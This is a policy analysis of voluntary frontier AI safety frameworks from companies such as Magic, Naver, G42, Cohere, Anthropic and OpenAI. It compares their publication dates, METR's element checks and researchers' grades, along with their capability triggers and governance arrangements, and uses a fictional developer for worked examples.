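| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) |
| 17 May 2024 | Google | Frontier Safety Framework |
| *21 May 2024* | | *Seoul commitments announced* |
| 17 June 2024 | Naver | AI Safety Framework |
| By August 2024 | Magic (signed February 2025) | AGI Readiness Policy |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta | Frontier AI Framework |
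| 6 February 2025 | G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework |
| 7 February 2025 | IBM | News post on its existing governance |
| *10 February 2025* | | *Paris summit opens* |
| 10 February 2025 | xAI | Draft Risk Management Framework; full version on 20 August 2025 |
| 11 February 2025 | Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework |
| January to March 2025 | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia (signed February 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework; Frontier Model Safety Framework; Frontier AI Risk Assessment |
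| Undated, around February 2025 | Samsung | AI Safety Framework for on-device AI |
| Nothing known | Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI | |

The exact dates for Anthropic and Meta come from Stelling and colleagues, and METR's *Published company policies* also dates Anthropic's first version to September 2023. The range for Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia is an inference. All three were on METR's list by March 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that companies announced over half of the twelve or so existing frameworks in 2025. Five of the twelve are older, so the other seven must all date from that year.

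Five signatories issued their first document between 3 and 11 February 2025. Companies clearly responded to the deadline, though some published very little.

The count was much lower in 2024. In August, METR found three detailed policies among the signatories and mentioned Magic's in a footnote. A month later, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung counted four in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). They wrote that "another 13 companies" had signed in Seoul, so three of their four came from the original sixteen, and the fourth was presumably Magic's. Neither count included Naver's framework, which brought the total among the original sixteen to four by the end of 2024.

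By March 2025, the total depended on the definition:

| What counts as a framework | Of the original sixteen | Of all twenty |
|---|---|---|
| METR's list plus the documents from IBM and Samsung | 12 | 14 |
| METR's list | 10 | 12 |
| METR's list without xAI's draft | 9 | 11 |
| Documents that METR credited with capability thresholds, without xAI's placeholders | 7 | 8 |
| Documents that kept every part of the promise, according to The Midas Project | 6 | not assessed |

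"Twelve signatories published" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean twelve of all twenty signatories, by METR's list. It can also mean twelve of the original sixteen, if one adds IBM and Samsung to that list and leaves out Magic and Nvidia, which signed later. The Midas Project gave six of the sixteen an F. These may well be the same six original signatories that are missing from METR's list, but The Midas Project's announcement did not name the companies that received an F.

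### METR's nine elements

In March 2025, METR checked the newer frameworks for nine elements it had drawn from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The table shows its findings for the four smaller signatories that published complete frameworks.

| Element | Magic | Naver | G42 | Cohere | Others without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | No | Yes | No | Nvidia |
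| Security for model weights | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Deployment mitigations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | No | Yes | Yes | No | xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | No | Yes | No | Amazon, xAI, Nvidia |
| Elicitation | No | No | Yes | No | xAI, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Meta, Nvidia |
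| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | xAI, Nvidia |
| Updates to the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| **Total** | **7** | **5** | **9** | **3** | |

A "yes" means only that an element is present, and the marks also depend on how METR reads a text. In its December 2025 edition, METR newly credited Cohere with deployment mitigations, which raised its total to four. Cohere does not appear to have changed its framework since the previous edition, so METR probably read it more generously. METR also newly credited Nvidia with conditions for halting development, although Nvidia's current document contains none. The totals for Magic, Naver and G42 stayed the same.

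### Criteria and grades

Stelling and colleagues describe two proposals for judging the quality of the frameworks. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung offered seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and the Federation of American Scientists published another nine, including clarity and robustness. Neither proposal included grades for actual companies.

Stelling and colleagues graded the companies on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis covers its thresholds and the level of risk it would accept. Risk treatment covers safeguards and continued testing. Governance covers who makes decisions about risk and who checks them.

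A company scored 0 per cent on a criterion for not mentioning the subject, 10 per cent for barely acknowledging it, and up to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. "We may consider" earned less than "we will". One researcher gave the initial scores for the first three groups of criteria, another did so for governance, and two more reviewed the results. They graded only the published frameworks, so a company got no credit for good practice it described elsewhere.

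The Future of Life Institute used a different method for its July 2026 grades. It borrowed the indicators and some of the evidence from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues worked, but left the grading to an independent panel of seven experts. The experts graded the subjects they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues: overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Governance | Future of Life Institute: safety frameworks |
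|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | Not covered |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | Not covered |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | Not covered |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | D |
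| Nvidia | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | Not covered |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | Not covered |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | Not covered |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | Not covered |
| Zhipu AI | No framework | | | | | D− |
| Mistral AI | No framework | | | | | F |

The percentages are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. To get full marks on risk tolerance, a company would have to state both the severity and the likelihood of harm it would accept, and no company did. A framework that combined the best existing text on every criterion would score only 54 per cent.

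The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft all had METR's nine elements by December 2025. Their scores here still range from 18 to 34 per cent, so a checklist of elements misses substantial differences between them.

G42's third place should be interpreted with caution, because METR and SaferAI both helped with its framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role in a footnote, and three of the six authors had also co-written the paper that the criteria came from. Even if nobody favoured G42, a company that takes advice from the people who write the criteria is likely to cover what they consider important.

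G42's lead over Google DeepMind also comes entirely from governance. Averaged across the other three groups, G42 scores about 20 per cent and Google DeepMind about 23 per cent. Google DeepMind's document was also later, version 3.0 from September 2025. Stelling and colleagues lowered several of its marks because the company had made its wording vaguer since version 2.0. For instance, its threshold for AI research no longer includes the example of doubling the pace of AI progress. The gap would probably have been smaller if Stelling and colleagues had compared the versions in force at the Paris summit.

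The differences among Magic, Naver and Cohere are too small to support a ranking. Naver scored 90 per cent on one governance criterion for leaving final decisions to its board or a risk management committee. That criterion carries 2.5 per cent of the total weight, so it contributes 2.25 of Naver's 10 points, and without it Naver would be level with Cohere.

The Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly by their models' performance on a public leaderboard in April 2026, so it left out Naver, Magic, G42 and Cohere. For those four, the percentages from Stelling and colleagues are the most detailed grades available.

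The institute graded two companies that had no framework. One of them, Zhipu, received a D−, with some credit for having a dedicated safety team and signing relevant commitments. xAI had a framework but scored only one step higher, and its grade is based on evidence that predates the framework's current version.

### Why the graders disagree

Some disagreements between reviewers come from definitions. In December 2025, METR credited OpenAI, Meta and Amazon with rules on the timing and frequency of evaluations, while Stelling and colleagues gave all three 0 per cent for evaluation frequency. METR accepted a promise to test at certain stages, such as before deployment and during training. Stelling and colleagues wanted a fixed interval between tests, or an increase in computation or performance that would require a new one. Their standard is more useful for a model that stays on the market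 for a year while its developer keeps improving it.

Other differences between ratings come from the choice of evidence. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta described its threat scenarios and post-release monitoring more explicitly. They note that AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent in a broader assessment of how the companies behave. Both results can be right, since a company can write a better document than its competitor and still do less about safety.

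A few marks are debatable. On stopping development when safeguards are inadequate, Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50 per cent, the joint highest score, and G42 25 per cent, but the reverse would fit the companies' wording better. G42 wrote that it must pause development of a model it cannot secure. Stelling and colleagues themselves called xAI's commitment "heavily hedged" and quoted the company as saying that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system.

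Cohere's score of 10 per cent for explaining which risks it left out also looks harsh. Citing academic literature earns credit under this criterion, and Cohere linked to a research review. But the review covered only biology, and Cohere also excluded nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI.

### What the smaller firms left out

The best-documented omission is a commitment to elicit models' full capabilities during evaluations. METR found no such commitment from Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI or Nvidia, and Stelling and colleagues scored all five companies at 0 per cent on elicitation.

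Suppose the invented company Larkfield has a model with a one-in-ten chance of breaking into any of the fifty practice networks on a single attempt. If the testers allow one attempt at each network, the model will break into about five, short of the trigger of ten. If they allow five independent attempts at each, with the same chance of success, it will break into about twenty. A company that sets a threshold without a rule on elicitation can therefore determine, perhaps unintentionally, whether its model crosses it. Among the smaller firms, this applies mainly to Magic, because Naver and Cohere had no capability threshold.

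Halting rules are the next most common omission. Of these four firms, only G42 has what METR counts as halting rules for both development and deployment. Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness at a large firm, giving Google DeepMind 10 per cent for its policy on pausing, the same as Naver and less than Magic or G42.

Magic and Naver also scored 0 per cent for sharing the results of their evaluations, although publishing a test score takes little work once a company has run the test. Cohere scored 43 per cent, the same as Google DeepMind. Anthropic had the highest score, 77 per cent.

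On security for model weights, G42 scored 34 per cent, ahead of Google DeepMind's 25. Cohere got 19 per cent, Magic 6 and Naver 0. Amazon led with 74 per cent after filling nearly three pages with details such as its encryption standards. A large cloud company already has such protections to describe, but a start-up may have to build them first.

The smaller firms' coverage of dangers is also uneven. Of the four, only Magic covered automated AI research, and only Magic and Naver covered any form of loss of control. None of them scored above 5 per cent for measures to show that a capable model would not act against its developers' wishes. The leaders also scored poorly on this, and the highest score was OpenAI's 30 per cent.

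### Where a smaller firm was more specific

Stelling and colleagues gave Naver 90 per cent for evaluation frequency because it promises quarterly reviews. Only Anthropic scored higher, with 100 per cent. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent and OpenAI 0.

G42 scored 90 per cent, the highest of the twelve companies, for describing how secure a model must be at each level of capability. Google DeepMind scored 75 per cent, Anthropic 50 and OpenAI 10. Stelling and colleagues credited G42 for how fully it described the levels, and did not penalise it for the overlap between levels 3 and 4.

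Cohere scored highest on prioritising risks, with 75 per cent, because it rated harms by both likelihood and severity. Anthropic scored 25 per cent and OpenAI 10 per cent. Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen much more serious dangers to work on, but they explained less about how they ranked them.

Magic, a small start-up, tied for first place on numerical thresholds with Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon, all with just 25 per cent. Naver, Cohere, Meta and Nvidia got 0. Including a coding score was enough for Magic to tie for first, mostly because numbers are so rare in these documents.

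Companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers may have something to learn from the others, or that companies behind the frontier may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

The evidence so far slightly favours the less flattering explanation. Naver dropped its quarterly reviews and appears not to have published any results from them, and G42's framework page has no link to the transparency report the company promised. But companies at the frontier do not always keep their promises either, as Anthropic also withdrew its pledge to pause training.

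## Rules that delay duties until a developer nears the frontier

Magic and G42 both promised to run tests that require few resources from the start, and to do more resource-intensive work, such as full dangerous-capability evaluations, only if the results showed it was needed. In its March 2025 survey, METR described them as developers that had not yet trained frontier models and were postponing intensive evaluations until they approached that level. Naver's rules partly followed the same approach. METR has also written a template that any developer behind the frontier can copy.

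Larger companies also test in two stages. Microsoft, for example, first gives each model a "leading indicator assessment" and examines it in depth only if it shows frontier capabilities. But a small developer may stay in the first stage for years, so the condition for moving to the second is very important.

### Kinds of trigger

Magic set its threshold at a fixed score of 50 per cent on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, so two people who run the test in the same way will agree on whether a model has passed the threshold.

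Naver instead used growth as a trigger, bringing forward its quarterly review if a system's performance had risen sixfold. Such growth can mean that old test results are out of date, but it doesn't establish that a model has become dangerous, because a weak model can improve sixfold and still be harmless, while a strong one may become a threat after only a small improvement. Growth is therefore a good reason to repeat tests, but a poor basis for deciding when to start them. Naver dropped the rule in July 2026, when it moved away from what Edaily calls a "single, performance-centric standard".

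G42 relied on preliminary tests. An unclear result is enough to require an in-depth evaluation, whereas Magic has no duties for a model that scores 49 per cent. But G42 set no numerical threshold, so its own staff decide when a result is clear.

G42 also compared its models with those already on the market, and presumed that a model was below a threshold if it scored lower than another model that a thorough evaluation had cleared. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls such tests "relative capability assessments" and lists them among the common types.

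The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a stricter version of this rule, for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a later template based mainly on the code, sets out how a company could apply it. The reference model must have been on the market before 10 July 2025 or have passed a full assessment under the code. The company must also know enough about how the reference model works, which in practice means having built it or having its weights and training details. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and must not create any new risk scenario. A company following this template could not rely on a competitor's closed model, whereas G42 could if the scores and the evaluation were good enough.

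The EU rule also benefits large developers. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of a model at once. If the company can show that the largest is safe and gives the two smaller models similar safeguards, it has little left to do for the smaller models.

Comparison with other models can also suggest that a model is dangerous. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all decided, as a precaution, that their models might have reached a dangerous level in biology. In its later template, METR presumes that any model with similar scores on biological benchmarks has also reached that level, unless new evidence, such as a laboratory study, suggests otherwise. This lets a small company use the leading developers' expensive evaluations without repeating them.

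### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

In the earlier template, METR divides a company's duties into "Pre-Frontier Measures", which apply immediately, and "Frontier Measures". A company stays in the first stage only while all of its models meet three conditions:

1. They score below a general capability threshold, a set of limits on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The limits should be conservatively below the best results of early 2024.
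2. They score below "pre-hazard thresholds" on low-cost tests related to weapons, cyberattack and AI research. These limits should be well below the scores of both human experts and the leading models of early 2024.
3. They have had no special training on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences, beyond what is typical for a language model.

METR suggests benchmarks and gives reference scores, but leaves the limits blank for each company to fill in:

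| Subject | Example benchmark | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | MMLU | GPT-4o 85.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.3%, o1 91.8% |
| Mathematics | MATH | GPT-4o 76.6%, Grok 2 76.1% |
| Programming | HumanEval | GPT-4o 91.0% |
| Biology | ProtocolQA | GPT-4o 57.4%, o1-preview 73.1%, human experts 79% |
| Biology | BioLP-bench | GPT-4o 20%, o1 33%, average expert 38.4% |
| Cyberattack | eyeballvul (finding flaws in real software) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1%, Claude 3 Opus 14.1% |
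| AI research | LiveCodeBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

In the first stage, the company tests its most advanced models during development and before deployment, and publishes the scores with each release. It also estimates how much more training computation would take a model past the limits. It gives these estimates to its chief executive, and discusses them with an outside auditor every three to six months.

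If a model fails any one of the three conditions, the company must run a full evaluation. It repeats the evaluation at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated. The testers identify tasks that a dangerous ability would require, and try to show that the model cannot do them even after the kind of effort an attacker with the weights might make. For example, a model that cannot work out why a laboratory protocol failed probably cannot guide a beginner through making a pathogen.

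The company may not train a leading model further until a third party has approved a written argument that the next step will not cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards. If it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluation that its security matches the model's abilities, it halts frontier development until it can. METR warns that these later measures may still be inadequate for companies building the most advanced models.

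### One developer under every rule

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, finishes a new model every six months and uses twice as much computation to train each one as it used for the last, so training computation per model quadruples every year. Each doubling adds eight points to the model's LiveCodeBench score and five to its ProtocolQA score.

Under METR's template, Larkfield sets limits of 40 per cent on LiveCodeBench and 45 per cent on ProtocolQA, and it never reaches its other limits. Under G42's rule, it compares its models with an outside model that scored 48 per cent on ProtocolQA and was cleared in a thorough evaluation.

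| Month | Training computation | LiveCodeBench | ProtocolQA | Trigger first met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 22% | 36% | None |
| 6 | 2× | 30% | 41% | None |
| 12 | 4× | 38% | 46% | Pre-frontier template (biology above 45%) |
| 18 | 8× | 46% | 51% | G42's rule (no longer below the outside model) |
| 24 | 16× | 54% | 56% | Magic's rule (coding above 50%) |

Naver's rule would apply earliest, with a review in month 3, provided Larkfield's models count as "frontier" systems. At fourfold growth a year, computation grows by about 41 per cent in a quarter and takes about 15 months to rise sixfold (log 6 ÷ log 4 = 1.29 years), so the quarterly date would come first. The sixfold rule would matter only if Larkfield rented a much larger cluster and multiplied its computation by six within three months. Naver prescribed no tests for these reviews, so this duty would also be the easiest to meet.

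The template applies from month 12 because of biology, although the coding score is still under its limit. Larkfield must then run further full evaluations by months 18 and 24. The fourfold rule alone would not require another until month 24. Better algorithms would bring that date forward, because they count towards effective compute. If they multiply it by 2.8 a year, as Anthropic estimated for the leading models, effective compute grows about elevenfold a year in total and quadruples in about seven months, which is still later than the six-month deadline.

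Under G42's rule, Larkfield must carry out the in-depth evaluation in month 18, unless other preliminary results rule out danger. It could also do so later if a thorough evaluation clears another company's model that scores 60 per cent, because Larkfield could then presume that its own month-18 and month-24 models are safe.

By month 24, when Magic's rule applies, the template would have required three full evaluations from Larkfield. Magic must then halt development if its evaluations are not ready.

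Most of this order depends on the invented scores, but whatever the scores, the template can never apply later than Magic's rule as long as Larkfield keeps LiveCodeBench among its tests and runs it in the same way. METR wants the limit to be significantly below 48.8 per cent, so Magic's threshold of 50 per cent is too high by METR's standard.

### Low cost and an early date

The strongest argument for delaying duties is that some tests require far more people and time than others. A company can automate a benchmark such as LiveCodeBench and run it on every new model, but the trial by Hong and colleagues took 153 people eight weeks, and Amazon's study of weapons planning needed 527 participants. A company the size of Magic in 2024, with 23 employees, could hardly run such studies before each release. It would also learn little from testing how much a model helps novices in a laboratory if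 the model still fails most written questions about laboratory work.

A numerical trigger also requires the company to run an evaluation as soon as a model's score meets it. Without a trigger, managers can keep arguing that a model is not yet dangerous enough to justify an expensive evaluation, and they are most likely to argue this when a release is close.

The forecasts in METR's template should also give some notice. After its month-6 model, Larkfield could extend the line through its two scores, 36 and 41 per cent, and expect to reach its biology limit of 45 in about month 11. That would leave five months to hire evaluators and find a third party to review their work. Real scores rise less evenly, and a forecast from two results could easily be wrong by several months. Still, it is better than Magic's arrangement, which gives no warning before a training run ends.

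### Contaminated tests and unequal settings

A model may have seen a benchmark's answers during training. If duties start at a fixed score, the resulting error is usually on the safe side, because memorised answers raise the score. The duties then start early, and the company runs an evaluation it did not need.

Under a comparison rule, contamination can hide a danger. Suppose the outside model in Larkfield's comparison scored 48 per cent on ProtocolQA because it had memorised some answers, and would score only 42 per cent on questions it had never seen. Larkfield's month-12 model, which scored 46 per cent without memorised answers, would look weaker than the outside model although it is stronger. Running both models on new questions under the same conditions would correct this. For relative assessments, the Frontier Model Forum likewise advises choosing benchmarks carefully and using standard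 settings.

Test settings can matter as much as contamination. In METR's table, GPT-4o's ProtocolQA score uses the most common answer from 32 attempts at each question, but its BioLP-bench score comes from single attempts. If Larkfield based its ProtocolQA limit on GPT-4o's 57.4 per cent and then gave its own model one attempt per question, the model would probably look further below GPT-4o than it is. METR allows repeated attempts and written reasoning "where appropriate", but requiring the same settings as for the reference score would be safer.

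### Coding scores and biological risk

Under Magic's rule, Larkfield could release its month-12 and month-18 models without testing them on biology, even though their ProtocolQA scores were rising. A coding score partly reflects general ability, but a company could train a model heavily on virology papers without improving its coding.

METR's template deals with most of this problem by testing biology separately. Its third condition also covers the biological design tools that G42's comparison could miss, because training on more biological data than is typical is enough to require a full evaluation. METR does not specify how much is more than typical, which leaves some room for judgement.

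Even a biology benchmark is only loosely related to real attacks. METR calls simple benchmarks "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities" and writes in the later template that there is no clear mapping from scores to real-world harm. This is a serious objection to using a benchmark to decide whether a model is safe to release. It has less force against using one as a trigger, which only has to show when a closer look is worthwhile. If the trigger comes too early, the company runs one unnecessary evaluation.

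A trigger that comes too late is worse than one that comes too early, so the limits need to be low. The AI Security Institute found that models first reached its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and that the best now exceed it by up to 60 per cent. Limits set well below the performance of the leading models of early 2024 should therefore take effect before or around the time a model reaches expert level, if the chosen benchmark measures similar knowledge.

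### Improvement after training

Magic checks its models at the end of a training run, but people can make a finished model much more capable with fine-tuning, better tools or more time to reason. In the first stage of its template, METR requires tests during development and before deployment. It also asks companies testing AI agents to try several sets of tools and read the transcripts for simple failures. But the six-monthly evaluations begin only in the second stage, so a company could release a model just below the limits and never test it again.

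METR's answer is the safety margin, but the margin may not last long. Larkfield set its LiveCodeBench limit about nine points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, a gap that at its rate of progress equals slightly more than one doubling of computation. Anthropic estimated that, for the leading models, improvements after training were equivalent to a threefold increase in computation each year. At that rate, a model just under Larkfield's limit would catch up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about eight months.

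Microsoft has a better solution. It promises to repeat the cheap tests as well, with a leading indicator assessment at least every six months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. A small developer could afford this, since it would only be rerunning the same benchmarks with newer tools. Repeating the tests helps less once a model's weights are public.

Testers may also fail to draw out everything a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators can probably outperform amateur attackers but may not match a state with specialist staff. A score below the trigger is therefore better evidence about what a lone criminal could do with a model than about what an intelligence agency could do with stolen weights. But an agency would have less reason to steal a weak model if stronger ones were available.

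### Who chooses the number

A company that writes its own trigger can set it high enough to avoid any duty for years. METR's blanks make this possible, and "early 2024" is looser than it appears because the table includes o1, which OpenAI released later that year. A company could set its MMLU limit at 90 per cent, above the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and point out that this is still below o1's score.

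The reference scores make such a choice visible, because a reader can see that a LiveCodeBench limit of 70 per cent is not below the reference score of 48.8. METR also requires the company to publish every change to its limits, with links to earlier versions. A company can still choose a weak limit, but it would be hard to do so unnoticed. G42's rule is harder for outsiders to check, because G42 did not name the benchmarks or outside models it would use.

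### A frontier that keeps moving

Suppose Larkfield defined its trigger as matching the best models available, and it stayed two years behind the leaders while both increased their computation fourfold each year. Its models would always use a sixteenth of the leaders' computation, so the trigger would never apply. Yet after three years, its models would use 64 times as much computation as when it started. The Seoul footnote and Naver's definition of "frontier" systems both have this weakness.

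One defence of delaying these duties is that a model adds little danger if attackers can already get a better one. This defence fails if the leading developers keep their models behind filters and account checks while Larkfield publishes its weights.

A fixed reference date keeps the trigger from receding as rivals improve, and METR uses one in both templates. But fixed limits become easy to exceed. By June 2026 the best LiveCodeBench score was 91.6 per cent, according to AGI Clock (2026), an unofficial tracker. A limit below 48.8 per cent would by then require full evaluations every six months from the developers of many models far behind the leaders. If the company raised the limit just because its rivals had improved, the trigger would recede again.

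G42's comparison is a reasonable compromise. Its reference point can rise over time, but only to the level of a model that a thorough evaluation has cleared, so it can never rise past a model already found dangerous. The quality of the outside evaluation is therefore crucial, because if the evaluators were wrong about the reference model, every company that relied on it would repeat the mistake. In that case, METR's later template requires a company to find another reference model or complete a full assessment, but it allows six months, and the company's own model could remain on sale in the meantime.

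## Who decides and who checks

When a model reaches a trigger, the company must decide whether to hold it back. Cohere leaves that decision to its Chief Scientist, Naver to its board of directors, and G42 to committees of executives. Some companies also promised outside checks, which could range from trying to break into the company's software to auditing how it follows its framework.

### Decisions at the smaller companies

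Cohere has the shortest chain of command. Its chief executive delegates to the Chief Scientist the "final authority" over whether a product is safe, secure and ready for customers. The Chief Scientist relies partly on a final evaluation of performance and safety by the company's "modeling organization", so the people who build the model also test it before launch. Cohere does not name anyone who can overrule the Chief Scientist, though the chief executive could presumably take back the decision. Its Responsibility Council informs product and business decisions, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team.

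Under Naver's 2024 framework, staff from different teams discussed risks in the Future AI Center. A working group chose which issues to raise, and the board or its risk management committee made the final decision. The working group had a lot of influence because Naver set no rule on which issues had to reach the directors, who could not stop a model they had never heard about.

Naver added an AI Safety Center in March 2026, placing it in the corporate responsibility organisation rather than a product team. Under Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), service teams apply the rules with the centre's guidance, and the board still makes the final decision. Naver writes that the centre "maintains its independence", and its position in the company supports this, but Naver does not specify whether the centre can block a launch that a service team wants. A board can hardly examine every shopping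 or search feature, so the service teams and the centre probably settle most cases between them.

Magic's engineers run the coding benchmarks themselves, "potentially in collaboration with external advisers", according to the passages METR quotes. Every quarter, a designated employee sends the board the latest scores and a report on how far Magic has implemented its policy. The directors should therefore notice if the promised evaluations are late. Magic is required to seek outside advice only when it changes its thresholds or benchmarks, and the board must also approve those changes. In the quoted passages, Magic does not name anyone who decides whether a model is safe to release. Its rule to halt if evaluations are missing hardly needs such a person, but someone has to judge whether a model has crossed a red line and whether the safeguards are good enough.

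G42 has the most elaborate system. Its governance board had four members: the company's top lawyer, its head of technology risk and the two executives in charge of responsible AI. None of these jobs is to build or sell models. The board reviewed the most capable models, investigated possible breaches of the framework and reported serious ones to the Executive Leadership Committee. Stelling and colleagues found that only G42, of the twelve companies, had a dedicated management-level risk committee.

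By October 2025, a Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee had taken over the board's role at G42, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). A separate committee reviews AI products across the group and can halt a project in extreme cases. If either committee finds a risk too high and the developers cannot reduce it, the project does not go ahead.

That is the clearest power to halt at any of the four companies. Who gives the final approval is less clear, because G42 requires a committee to sign off before launch but also writes that its Responsible AI Team is responsible for signing off on projects. G42 described the executive council at the top of the system as "ready to actively engage", which suggests that the council had done little by then.

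### Decisions at the leading developers

Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving training and deployment decisions and making sure the policy has enough resources. The officer and the chief executive receive the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. They share their decisions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the company's directors. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer's role is to make decisions or to challenge decisions made by others.

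OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leadership decides, and the board can overrule the leadership. Under version 2 of the framework, the leadership can also act without the group's participation.

Google DeepMind named three councils that might approve its response when a model reaches a threshold: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. It listed them with "and/or", so an outsider cannot tell which councils must approve a response. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, though these grades cover more than the frameworks.

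The table describes each company's published rules, together with METR's reviews of Anthropic's and OpenAI's work.

| Company | Decision-maker | Independence from product teams | Power to halt | Outside reviewer | Publication of findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Chief Scientist | Low: model builders run the final evaluation | Chief Scientist can refuse a launch | Security testers; no compliance review | Publishes its own test results, with no promise about outsiders' findings |
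| Naver | Board or its risk management committee | Safety centre sits outside the product teams | Not stated in version 2.0 | Experts who give advice | Regular progress reports by Naver |
| Magic | Not named; board receives quarterly reports | Low: engineers run the benchmarks | Policy requires a halt, but nobody is named to order it | Advisers, required only for changes to thresholds or benchmarks | None promised |
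| G42 | Frontier committee, review committee and Responsible AI Team | High: separate committees | Review committee can halt projects | Annual external reviews promised | Annual report by G42; no audit findings so far |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Partial: the chief executive also runs the business | Both approve training and deployment | Compliance review about once a year promised; METR has reviewed its risk reports | Publishes summaries of its own reports; METR publishes its reviews |
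| OpenAI | Leadership; board can overrule | Partial: advisory group, which leadership can bypass | Leadership or board | Audits promised; METR has reviewed its methods for testing gpt-oss | Publishes its own findings for major releases, with no promise about outsiders' findings |
| Google DeepMind | One or more of three councils | Unclear | Councils can refuse to approve a response plan | Outside evaluators, if needed | None promised |

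### Testing, comment and audit

Companies use phrases like "external review" for several different activities, most of which would not reveal that a company had broken its own rules.

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, has promised to add safeguards once a model breaks into ten of its fifty practice networks. A new model breaks into twelve, and Larkfield releases it without the safeguards. Before the launch, Larkfield hires a security firm to run a *penetration test*, an authorised attempt to break into the company's systems, and the firm finds that the model's weights are well protected. A bank then tests the model on its own invoices and is satisfied. A year earlier, an academic had read a draft of the framework and thought ten was a sensible limit. All three did their jobs properly, but none of them saw the test result showing that the model had passed the limit.

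A *compliance review* would probably have found the problem, because the reviewer compares what the company did with what it promised and would ask for the test records. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an *adequacy review*, in which an outsider judges whether the rules and the way a company applies them are good enough. A company can pass either review and fail the other. An adequacy reviewer might conclude that Larkfield's limit should have been five.

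Independent firms test the security of Cohere's software before significant releases, and customers can run extra tests before they launch a product built on its models. These customer tests are useful because a customer such as a bank knows its own needs better than Cohere does, but a bank has no reason to test whether a model would help a stranger with a cyberattack. Cohere's red-teaming exercises "may include" outsiders such as the American standards agency NIST. Cohere also thanked researchers at the civil-society organisations Centre for Democracy and Technology and Ada Lovelace Institute for their comments on the framework. It did not promise an outside review of whether it complies with the framework.

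Naver seeks advice from independent experts on safety evaluations and important decisions, and works with South Korea's AI Safety Institute. This could be more valuable than expert comments on a draft framework because it continues while Naver applies the rules. But the advisers see only what Naver brings to them, and Naver did not promise to publish their advice.

G42 seems to have promised both kinds of review. It promised an annual external review "to ensure adequacy" in its framework and annual external reviews "to ensure compliance" in its press release. It also planned internal audits. METR and SaferAI would be awkward choices for the adequacy review because both helped with the framework. They would have less of a conflict of interest in a compliance review, which only checks whether G42 followed the rules.

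### Which outside reviews took place

Homewood and colleagues named Anthropic and G42 as the two companies that had committed to compliance reviews by May 2025. Neither appears to have published the results of one.

In its October 2025 report, G42 still described its external audits as a future plan, writing that "we will conduct annual external governance audits". If the first year is counted from the framework's publication, the first audit was due by February 2026. G42 may have conducted it privately, since it had not promised to publish the auditor's findings.

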